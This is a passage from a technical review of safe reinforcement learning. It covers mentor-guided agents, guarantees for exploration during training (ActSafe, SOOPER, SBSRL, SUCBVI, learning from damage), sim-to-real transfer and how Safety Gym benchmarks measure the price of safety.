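Asking the mentor helps only if the answers also apply to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Suppose the mentor slows the robot down when a person is 2 metres away, and L is 0.01 per metre. If the robot copies that action at 2.1 metres, the added risk is at most one in a thousand.

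### When too few questions guarantee disaster

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that safety is impossible in general. For any agent whose number of questions to the mentor grows sublinearly with the length of the run, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the run is long enough.

In the construction, each situation is a point drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. The risk of the risky action is zero at the edges of a section and rises towards the middle as steeply as L allows.

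Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent can only guess in them, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. A wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together the wrong choices reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000. Knowing L and the whole sequence of situations beforehand does not help the agent.

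The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, the wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent choosing it every time would still have at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

The impossible cases arise only when the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex. The positive result assumes that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Learning theorists measure this simplicity in two ways. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of situations for which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner. For rules of the form "brake if a person is closer than x metres", with x unknown,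 the VC dimension is 1 and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the positive result also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in any one spot.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar situations. At each step:

1. The learner proposes an action, based on the policies in the class that have best matched the mentor's answers so far.
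2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took this same action.
3. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learner keeps improving.

The learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and the test limits the harm each one can do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with a better bound on the number of questions but a slightly weaker bound on the risk. If n numbers describe a situation, the agent makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, each with a risk of at most T^(−1/(n+1)), up to constants and logarithms. The total risk is therefore at most T^(−1/(2n+2)), up to the same factors, and the share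 of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks at the same rate.

| Numbers describing a situation | Length of run | Bound on added risk over the run | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ steps (23 days) | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 10⁸ steps | 27% | 27% |
| 6 | 10²⁸ steps | 1% | 1% |

The second row is a poor guarantee, and the run in the third would last hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. Even in the first row, a robot that makes fifty decisions a second would ask its mentor a question every two seconds on average for 23 days. These are upper bounds, so an agent may do better, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

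To recognize unfamiliar situations, the agent also needs an exact measure of how far the present situation is from earlier ones, though it does not need to know L or the best way to describe a situation. In the 2025 paper's medical example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure must place them far apart. Detecting unfamiliar inputs this reliably remains an open problem in machine learning.

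### From survival to reward

A supply robot has to make its deliveries as well as avoid catastrophe. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can achieve sublinear regret in its rewards, with a sublinear number of questions, if some actions are irreversible and it is never reset. Plaut and colleagues showed a year later that it can, even with infinitely many states.

They measure regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor's first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the agent's leads to a reward of 0 forever, the agent's regret over T steps is at least T − 1, even if it acts optimally from then on. They criticise asymptotic optimality for giving the agent credit for that later behaviour, since a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

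The proof needs no new algorithm. It splits the regret into what the agent loses by ending up in worse states than the mentor and what it loses by acting worse in the states it is in. Local generalisation now also applies to the transition probabilities, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. If the total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, the regret in reward is at most (T+1)R. Roughly, R limits the chance that the agent makes an irreversible mistake, which can lose it at most T points. In the first row of the table, R is 1 per cent, so the agent loses at most about 1 per cent of the maximum reward.

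The guarantee is only that the agent will match the mentor. The agent in the 2025 paper learns only from the mentor's answers, not from the rewards it receives, so it would be timid if its mentor were. Plaut and colleagues credit Vanessa Kosoy with a stronger result from 2019, that an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the optimal one. But that result requires a finite number of states and of possible environments. The mentor's safety matters in every version, because zero regret relative to a reckless mentor is worthless. The 2024 paper suggests that where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

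### How far the theorem reaches

The most common reply to Cohen, Catt and Hutter is that their agent has to prepare for too many possibilities. One commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that the theorem covers every possible universe, including those in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the commenter argued, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively.

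As this objection points out, the proof depends on the "Try Everything" lemma, which requires the class to include an environment where driving down the stairs one more time brings the maximum reward forever. An engineer who knows that a fall destroys the robot can leave that environment out of the class. An agent can then be asymptotically optimal in every remaining environment without ever testing the stairs. Engineers nearly always have some knowledge of this kind, but how much a robot needs in practice is a separate question.

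Cohen accepted that physics is very unlikely to change, but answered that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still either give up some knowledge, and perhaps a good policy, or risk destroying itself. The hospital's engineer may know about stairs but not about a magnetic scanner behind an unmarked door. The theorem still applies to any hazards the engineer's knowledge does not cover, provided that the class includes an environment in which risking them earns more reward.

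The theorem also puts no time limit on when either the danger or the optimal behaviour will appear. Leike notes that asymptotic standards ignore any finite number of steps, so an agent can be arbitrarily lazy for a million years and still meet them. A robot with a service life of ten years might never try the stairs, but if it explores that slowly, its owner will not see optimal behaviour either.

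An event that becomes inaccessible is not always a loss. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. Nor would anyone say this of a delivery robot because a locked door keeps it out of a stairwell. A perfect safety filter is designed to make failure inaccessible. For a machine with a narrow task and known hazards, an engineer can therefore keep the classical goal of optimality in the limit, as long as something other than the agent's own trial and error has already made irreversible mistakes impossible.

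## Whether a limit can be learned without crossing it

A robot faces two identical doors, one to a corridor and one to a stairwell. If it can't tell them apart using its sensors or its programming, no objective will help it choose. With a penalty for falling, a cost budget of zero or a safety value, it still has a 50 per cent chance of picking the stairwell, because each of these specifies how bad a fall is without identifying which door leads to one. The robot can avoid the choice by standing still, but somebody has to know beforehand that standing still is safe.

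Researchers who prove guarantees for the training period agree that safe exploration requires some prior knowledge. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as keeping every intermediate policy safe, not only the final one. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about how the robot responds to its actions. The minimum knowledge needed is still an open question.

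### Learning about danger from a distance

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 m/s, and its engineer knows only that the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s². In the worst case the car needs 16.7 metres to stop, so on the first run it brakes 16.7 metres from the wall. It measures its deceleration as 5 m/s², give or take 0.5. The worst case is now 4.5 m/s², so the car can wait until 11.1 metres. After more runs the margin of error shrinks to 0.1 m/s², and the car brakes at 10.2 metres, close to the true limit of 10 metres, without ever having crossed it.

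This works because braking early shows what would happen if the car braked late. An oil patch in the last five metres would make the early results misleading. The engineer's lower bound on deceleration also has to be right. If ice reduces the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 4 m/s on its first run.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, apply the same reasoning to whole policies:

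1. The engineer supplies at least one policy whose expected cost per episode is within the budget, for instance from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.
2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the data so far. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action.
3. For each policy in the safe set, it works out the expected cost under the worst dynamics that fit within those margins.
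4. It adds a new policy to the set if that policy is so similar to one already there that even the largest possible difference in cost would stay within the budget.
5. From the safe set, it runs the policy that should visit the states where the model is least certain, and returns to the second step.

The algorithm first searches deliberately for uncertain states, then switches after a fixed number of episodes to maximising reward within the safe set. The search is needed because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a robot that only pursued reward might never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

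As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the final policy is close to the best this kind of expansion can reach. These guarantees require a great deal of data. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

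The fourth step is also very strict. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a change in the action changes the next state by at most the same amount. When a known policy leaves 10 points of the budget unused, a new policy qualifies only if its actions differ from the known policy's by no more than about one ten-millionth. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement. Their practical version accepts any policy whose cost stays within the budget under every plausible model.

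Expansion may also stop short of the best policy. Suppose a robot's load shakes loose between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s but is steady at higher speeds. A robot that starts slowly and raises its speed in safe steps will not go past 1.0 m/s. Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee a near-optimal result only among policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies.

In simulation, ActSafe explored a pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each and incurred no safety cost. A variant that planned with the model's best estimate and ignored its margin of error did incur safety costs. Both had the same budget, so the difference came from whether planning accounted for the model's uncertainty. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

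For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. They considered it impractical to keep a robot safe with an untrained network, so they did not count violations during a warm-up of 200,000 steps, which was less than 5 per cent of the data. After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods but still had some.

### Starting from a cautious policy

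While ActSafe explores, it can perform arbitrarily badly at its task. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, address this with a method called SOOPER, published in January 2026. The engineer supplies a cautious policy, the prior, which does the task safely but not very well. On the real robot, each step then works as follows:

1. The policy in training proposes an action.
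2. The algorithm adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and follows the prior from then on.
3. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior chooses.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the run has cost 4 so far. A proposal goes ahead if its estimated future cost is 5, but not if it is 7. The rule resembles a safety filter with a fallback policy, except that it checks a cost budget and improves with data. As the model becomes more certain, the estimates fall and the prior is used less often.

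The policy trains in the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the prior would take over. The agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there, so it gains by finding better routes that do not trigger the prior. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states. The agent's objective contains no constraint, and its safety on the robot comes from the prior and the rule for switching to it. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward per episode, counted from the first episode, goes to zero.

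The assumptions about the prior are demanding. The prior must stay within the budget under every model that fits the initial knowledge, and it must be at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state. If the knowledge comes from a simulator, the engineer needs a bound on how much the simulator can differ from the real robot.

The theory also adds a large penalty for uncertainty to the cost estimate. With γ = 0.99, six state variables, noise of 0.1, costs of at most 1 and a margin of error of two standard deviations, the penalty is about 6,800 points per unit of uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds almost 7 points at a step whose real cost is at most 1, so the robot can depart from the prior only where its model is nearly exact. The practical version measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and the guarantee still holds only if the truth lies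 within their spread.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks after training the priors on deliberately altered dynamics. It stayed within its cost limit on all five. Some other methods exceeded their limits despite starting from the same priors, which suggests that a good starting policy is not enough if the algorithm can depart from it freely. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres to a goal, making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, the reward was roughly double that of a prior from a simulator, and the measured cost stayed within its limit.

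Vignola and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind, including ActSafe, replace the worst-case calculation with heuristics and so lose their guarantee in practice. Their method, SBSRL, draws a finite number of random models and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in each. The guarantee holds if at least one of these models is close to the truth. If each model has a 5 per cent chance of being close in any one state variable, 99 per cent confidence requires about 37,000 models with three variables and 295 million with six. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee no longer applies with so few.

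All three methods limit an expected cost per episode. For the race car that Vignola and colleagues trained, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so a budget above zero allows some contact. The theory behind all three also assumes unbounded noise, which can make it impossible to guarantee that no step violates the limit.

### Learning from violations

An agent without a safe starting policy can still try to keep its violations few. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang) assumes only that some safe policy exists and that the agent receives a noisy reading of the cost in each state it visits. The paper measures violation by adding up the amount by which each step exceeds the limit, and steps below the limit do not reduce the total.

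Their algorithm, SUCBVI, is optimistic about safety. It treats a state as safe until the readings clearly show otherwise, and an action as safe until it has led to a dangerous state. Before each episode, it builds a shield from what it has observed so far, working backwards from the states it considers unsafe. It then plans for reward using only the actions the shield allows.

With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, the violations add up to at most

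√(ST) + S²AH²

apart from constants and logarithms. Xiong and colleagues also prove that the first term is unavoidable. For any algorithm that always loses no more than a twenty-fourth of the maximum reward, there is a problem in which its expected violations reach the order of √(ST).

A rough calculation shows where this term comes from. To detect that a state exceeds the limit by ε, the agent needs about 1/ε² noisy readings. Each reading adds ε to the total violation, so each state contributes about 1/ε. With T steps spread over S states, the agent can detect only excesses above about √(S/T). At that threshold, the S states together contribute about √(ST). The unavoidable violations are therefore small and hard to distinguish from safe behaviour. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the total stops growing with T.

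The second term accounts for learning where actions can lead. For the crude robot model, with 1,000 states, ten actions and episodes of 100 steps, this term is 10¹¹. Each step adds at most 1 to the total being bounded, so at fifty decisions a second the bound is uninformative for the first 63 years of driving.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, use even less information, a signal that is 1 when the robot suffers damage and 0 otherwise. They want a policy that causes damage with probability zero, and accept that some damage during training is unavoidable. In the simplest case, where each decision is a separate single step, the agent permanently drops an action the first time it causes damage. It therefore never drops a safe action, and each unsafe action causes damage exactly once. Unsafe actions with damage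 risks of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 take on average 2, 10 and 100 tries to find, respectively.

When damage comes later, the algorithm also rules out any action that has led to a state with no permitted actions left. The expected number of tries before it has found every unsafe action is at most

(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · log(SA + 1)

where L is the longest delay before damage appears and ρ is the smallest transition probability above zero. For the crude robot model with a delay of 55 steps and ρ = 0.1, that is about 52 million tries, or twelve days. A comparable bound for learning a policy to within one point of the best at γ = 0.99 is at least ten billion. Castellano and colleagues conclude that learning what is safe is easier than learning what is best, because the agent only has to detect that damage is possible and need not estimate any values.

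Rare dangers remain a problem. With ρ = 0.00001, the bound rises to more than 300 years, and an engineer who does not know ρ cannot tell when the search is complete. The algorithm must also be able to try any action in any state on demand. To test a real robot this way, somebody would have to place it at the top of the stairs and let it drive forward.

In a simulated test, a robot had to cross a square room with an obstacle in the middle. An agent that had first learned which actions were unsafe reached the goal in all 100 trips, while a standard agent reached it in 49, even after 50,000 episodes. But the first agent had already trained for two million episodes to learn about damage, and each of those episodes ended at a collision or after 100 steps.

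Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, extend the idea to robots that can survive a few bumps. For every action, they calculate the smallest number of bumps k that the robot must be able to afford:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

Here d is 1 if the move can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The calculation depends on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, trying each action about 214 times in each state is enough for 99 per cent confidence in the crude robot model.

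In their example, an agent limited to five units of damage per run always stops at five, while an agent limited to an average of five exceeds five in about a third of runs.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | Safe starting policy | Assumption about the dynamics | Resets | Information about cost | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect safety filter | Built into the filter | The filter recognises every safe action | Each run starts in a safe state | None needed | No failures |
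| Asking a mentor | The mentor | Similar situations carry similar risks | None | The mentor's answers | Added risk shrinks as the planned run gets longer |
| ActSafe | At least one | Smooth, with a known bound on model error | Every episode | Known cost function | Expected cost per episode within budget |
| SOOPER | One that is safe under every plausible model | Smooth, with a known bound on model error | Every episode | Known cost function | Expected discounted cost per episode within budget |
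| SBSRL | One that is safe under every plausible model, with a margin | Known bound on model error | Every episode | Known cost function | Expected cost per episode within budget |
| SUCBVI | None, but one must exist | Finitely many states | Every episode | Noisy reading in each state | Total violations grow more slowly than the number of steps |
| Learning from damage | None | Finitely many states, no extremely rare transitions | Any state on demand | Damage or no damage | Finite expected number of unsafe tries |

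The last two methods in the table do not require a safe policy at the start, and they are the only ones that learn by breaking the limit. They suit a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture better than a car, because the machine must still be able to run another episode after each violation. The other methods differ widely in what the agent maximises, but each relies on a trusted policy or filter. Safety during training therefore comes mainly from knowledge supplied beforehand. The objective still matters, because it determines whether the agent uses that knowledge at every step and which kind of harm the guarantee covers.

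### Training where violations cost nothing

A simulator seems to let a robot learn a limit without crossing it in the real world. A simulated robot can fall down the stairs a million times without harm, and a program can put it in any state on demand, which learning from damage requires. If the policy no longer changes after training, the real robot never has to explore.

The policy then relies on the simulator's knowledge of the limit, which may be wrong. Suppose the simulated brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the real ones 4.5. A policy that learned to brake 10.5 metres from the wall when travelling at 10 m/s never crashes in simulation, but hits the real wall at about 2.3 m/s. An engineer who knows that the real brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² can train for that worst case, and the car will brake at 12.5 metres. It is guaranteed to stop in time only if that lower bound is correct.

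Held, McCarthy and colleagues point out in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) that training a real robot in an isolated room has a similar weakness. The room has no people in it, so it does not represent the place where a robot that will work with people has to be safe.

They propose letting the robot adapt in the real world with little force at first. The expected damage is at most the share of steps on which the robot breaks its safety limit, multiplied by the maximum torque of its motors, if damage grows in proportion to torque. After each batch of runs, the algorithm estimates how much that share could rise because of the new policy and a new torque limit. It then sets

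torque limit = permitted damage / predicted share of unsafe steps

With a permitted damage of 1.3 and a predicted share of 50 per cent, the limit is 2.6 newton-metres. The robot may still cross its safety limit while learning, but gently.

Held and colleagues trained a simulated PR2, a two-armed robot, to swirl a cup without tilting it, then continued training on the real robot. The real arm appeared to have much more friction than the simulated one. They had to raise all torques by 30 per cent and start with a torque limit of 1.8 newton-metres, compared with 0.1 in their simulated tests.

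The method normally starts with a torque limit below the permitted damage, so that even constant violations would be acceptable. Here the starting limit was 1.8, above the permitted 1.3, so damage in the first runs would stay within the permitted level only if the robot held the cup safely on at least 28 per cent of steps. The measured damage did stay within that level in all three training runs. In a separate test with a cup full of almonds, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in just over eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits.

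### What evidence would settle the question

The two-door example is enough to show that an agent with no knowledge cannot guarantee its own safety. Experiments can show how much knowledge a real robot needs and how much error in that knowledge it can tolerate. A useful test would give several methods the same starting policy and the same model, then repeat the comparison with steadily worse models until each method failed. If all of them failed at about the same point, the knowledge would matter more than the objective, but if some lasted much longer, the way the algorithm used the knowledge would explain more of the result.

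Such a test would have to count every violation from the robot's first movement, including any during warm-up or earlier data collection. It would also need many more repetitions. If all five training runs of a race car stay within their limit, then at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true chance that a run breaks it could still be as high as 45 per cent. With three runs, it could be as high as 63 per cent. To show that fewer than one training run in a hundred breaks the limit, researchers would need 299 runs in a row without a violation.

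The robot should also have to return to the start by itself. If a person carries it back after every episode, the experiment does not test whether the robot can avoid places it cannot leave. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave learning without resets to future work, along with limits on individual states rather than on the expected total.

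## What simulated benchmarks show about the price of safety

The price of safety is the share of the reward lost by keeping a policy within a limit. In theory, finding it means comparing the best policy under the limit with the best policy overall. In practice, researchers train one agent with the limit and another without it on the same simulated task, and compare their scores.

### Safety Gym and the limit of 25

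OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a collection of simulated tasks that set the pattern for later comparisons. Its three robots are Point, which slides on a flat surface; Car, which drives on wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. It should also avoid hazards (circles marked on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random before every run, so an agent cannot memorise a route.

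In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei by default assign a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe contact and 0 to every other step. Every run in their experiments lasts 1,000 steps, even after a violation, so a robot that takes 20 steps to drive through a hazard incurs a cost of 20.

Later papers usually allow an average cost of 25 per run, the limit Ray and colleagues chose for their own Safety Gym experiments. Safety Gym itself has no set limit, so users choose their own. A limit of 25 permits unsafe contact on 2.5 per cent of steps. On the hospital robot's ten-minute trip, the same rate would mean 750 unsafe steps, or 15 seconds.

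Ray and colleagues also recommend measuring the average cost per step over all of training, so that early accidents count. By this measure, an agent that trains for ten million steps can take 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the limit.

### Lagrangian methods against CPO in 2019

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. They ran each both without a limit and with a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty that adjusts itself during training. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The table shows averages over 18 tasks with three random seeds each, relative to PPO without a limit.

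| | Return | Cost in excess of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return, largely because it kept breaking the limit. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, in which the Lagrangian method did worse. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO's updates, which matter more on harder tasks. They also left out the safety margin that the 2017 paper added and tuned every method by hand, so the test does not show the best that CPO can do.

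Safety constraints reduced reward much more when there were more obstacles. TRPO with a multiplier kept 51 per cent of PPO's return on the nine tasks with fewer unsafe objects and 15 per cent on the nine crowded ones. With the Doggo robot, it kept only 5 per cent. Unconstrained agents learned to walk with Doggo, and constrained agents learned to navigate with simpler robots, but constrained agents struggled to learn walking and navigation together. Some of the reward was therefore probably lost because the agents failed to learn, and a better algorithm might recover it.

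### A price that depends on the task and the code

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots and with tasks that reward a robot for running but set a speed limit. It kept the cost limit of 25. On six of these running tasks, PPO with a multiplier cut the average cost per run by 98 per cent, from about 743 to 13, and cut the return by 45 per cent.

Most of that loss probably comes from the speed limit itself. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, seven of the eight constrained methods achieved between 51 and 55 per cent of PPO's return. These different algorithms performed so similarly that a better one may have little room to improve on them.

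Results vary far more across the navigation tasks. When Car had to press buttons, the highest return from any constrained method was 8 per cent of PPO's, and that method exceeded the limit. But on three of the 20 navigation tasks, at least one constrained agent stayed within the limit and earned more than PPO. On the task where Point pushes a box, the method from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* earned more than five times as much as PPO.

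A safety limit can only rule out policies, so it can never raise the best attainable return. PPO must have been far from the best policy on that task. If its score were used to calculate the return lost to the limit, the result would be negative, which reflects PPO's training more than the effect of safety.

The return also depends on how an algorithm is implemented. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on a humanoid with a speed limit. All three kept to the cost limit, but they earned 71, 36 and 5 per cent of PPO's return. The choice of algorithm made much less difference. The eight constrained methods in Ji and colleagues' own code all earned between 64 and 73 per cent on the same task.

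The new tests partly reproduced the 2019 ordering. CPO exceeded the limit on 12 of the 20 navigation tasks, while PPO with a multiplier exceeded it on six. CPO stayed within the limit on all six running tasks, and PPO with a multiplier exceeded it on one. Ji and colleagues also found that the multiplier made costs fluctuate more during training.

### Rewarding caution before the limit

An ordinary penalty for excess cost does nothing until the policy is over the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sudden change makes training unstable near the limit. Their method, IP3O, gives a small bonus for staying below it. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty, before multiplication by a fixed factor of 20, is

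- x, if the policy is over the limit
- α(e^(x/α) − 1), which is negative and so acts as a bonus, if it is under

The bonus can never exceed α. With α = 0.5, a policy one unit below the limit receives 86 per cent of that maximum, so the agent gains little from becoming more cautious. The bonus can still pull the agent away from the best policy within the limit, and Hazra and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error.

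They compared IP3O with eight constrained methods on four running tasks, four navigation tasks with Point and Car, and four tasks from another suite, Bullet Safety Gym. The limit was 25 on every task. On the running tasks they set α to 0.5 and report better returns than the methods that kept to the limit. Two other methods had higher returns with Ant and the simulated cheetah, but exceeded the limit.

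Lowering α to 0.1 on the navigation tasks let the agent earn much more reward, especially when it had to reach goals, but it frequently exceeded the limit. In Bullet Safety Gym, α = 1 gave the best overall record of keeping to the limit, at slightly lower reward. α therefore trades safety against reward, but as with fixed penalties, an engineer cannot tell from its value what the resulting cost will be.

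Hazra and colleagues present these results as graphs and do not report the number of seeds, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the improvements are.

### Correcting the policy according to its sensitivity

Belouadah and colleagues published a more detailed comparison in 2026. Their method, CSPO, keeps the Lagrange multiplier and adds a correction whenever the policy exceeds the limit. The size of the correction depends on how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters.

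If the average cost is 5 over the limit and each unit of change in the parameters lowers it by 10, a step of half a unit brings it back to the limit, and a larger step overshoots. If each unit lowers the cost by only 1, the policy needs a step of five units. Each CSPO update is meant to remove only a fraction of the excess, because the method's estimates are noisy. Belouadah and colleagues set this fraction to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running.

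The experiments tested 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and ten million training steps. The table gives the return for three of the methods on six tasks, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit is 25.

| Task | CSPO | PPO with multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| Point, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) |
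| Car, goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) |
| Car, buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) |
| Ant, running | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) |
| Humanoid, running | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,213 (18.3) |

Among the methods that stayed within the cost limit, CSPO had the highest return on all four navigation tasks, but some of the results were close. When Car drove to goals, PPO with a multiplier had a slightly higher return than CSPO. PPO's measured cost was 26.8 ± 2.0, so it counts as unsafe, though its true cost may have been within the limit. With Ant, the two methods' confidence intervals for return overlap.

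On the cheetah task, four other methods achieved more reward than CSPO while staying within the cost limit. One of them, C-TRPO, achieved 37 per cent more at almost the same cost. The comparison may also favour CSPO slightly, because its correction had a separate setting for each kind of task, while the penalty method P3O used a factor of 20 for all of them.

CSPO still exceeded the cost limit during training. When Car drove to goals, CSPO's average cost was over the limit in about 117 of the 500 rounds, compared with 141 for PPO with a multiplier. CSPO needed about four rounds on average to get back under the limit, compared with seven. A round is 20,000 steps, so CSPO's average recovery took more than 80 runs' worth of driving. On some tasks, another method had fewer violations. With the humanoid, CUP was over the limit in 36 rounds and CSPO in 101.

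The table of results covers 12 methods, all of which have a limit. It can therefore show which method gets the most reward under a budget of 25, but not how much more reward an agent could get without a limit.

### Comparing objectives instead of algorithms

The comparisons by Hazra and colleagues and by Belouadah and colleagues test different ways of meeting the same kind of budget. Neither includes a method that limits the worst step of a run or learns a safety value, so they don't show whether a stricter objective would reduce reward further.

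Tests of earlier per-step methods partly show how safety constraints affect reward. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues reported that State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization balanced safety and reward better than existing methods on simulated robots. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported high rewards and few violations for the version that also limits the variance.

A higher score for a per-step method does not show that its objective sacrifices less reward. If the expected cost at every step is at most 0.025, the expected total over 1,000 steps is at most 25. Every policy that meets this per-step limit therefore meets a total budget of 25, but a policy can also meet the budget while exceeding the limit at some steps. The best policy under the budget must then earn at least as much reward as the best policy under the per-step limit. If a trained per-step agent earns more than a trained budget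 agent, either its algorithm learned better or the two limits did not correspond in this way.

Differences between algorithms can easily hide the effect of an objective. In Belouadah and colleagues' test with Car and goals, CSPO earned 27.1 points and CPPOPID, another multiplier method, earned 6.2, with both staying within the same budget. With the cheetah, CPPOPID did 39 per cent better than CSPO. Someone using only CPPOPID to measure how much reward a budget sacrifices would have found a very large loss on the first task and a modest one on the second.

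The filtered agents from Oh and colleagues earned at least as much reward as CPO with fewer violations, which is more useful evidence. But their filters had a fallback policy from earlier training, and a budget method given the same policy might also have done better.

### What the average cost leaves out

A method can rank first in these tests with 25 unsafe steps in every run, which makes the result nearly irrelevant to a task where a single collision is unacceptable. The ranking also puts stricter methods at a disadvantage. Among agents within the limit, Belouadah and colleagues highlight the one with the highest return, so an agent gains nothing by reducing its unsafe steps from 24 to 0, and loses its place if it gives up any reward to do so.

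One run can be more dangerous than another with the same number of unsafe steps. A robot that brushes the edge of a hazard 25 times, for one step each time, has the same total as one that drives straight through it for 25 steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each run and averaging it over runs. The first robot would score 1 and the second 25. This separates brief contacts from long ones, although a single unsafe step can still injure somebody.

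The averaging method can also hide bad results. Belouadah and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This keeps one lucky result from distorting the comparison of returns, but it also discards the highest costs, which matter most for safety. If the cost is 20 in four fifths of the measurements and 300 in the rest, the ordinary mean is 76, well over the limit, while the interquartile mean is 20.

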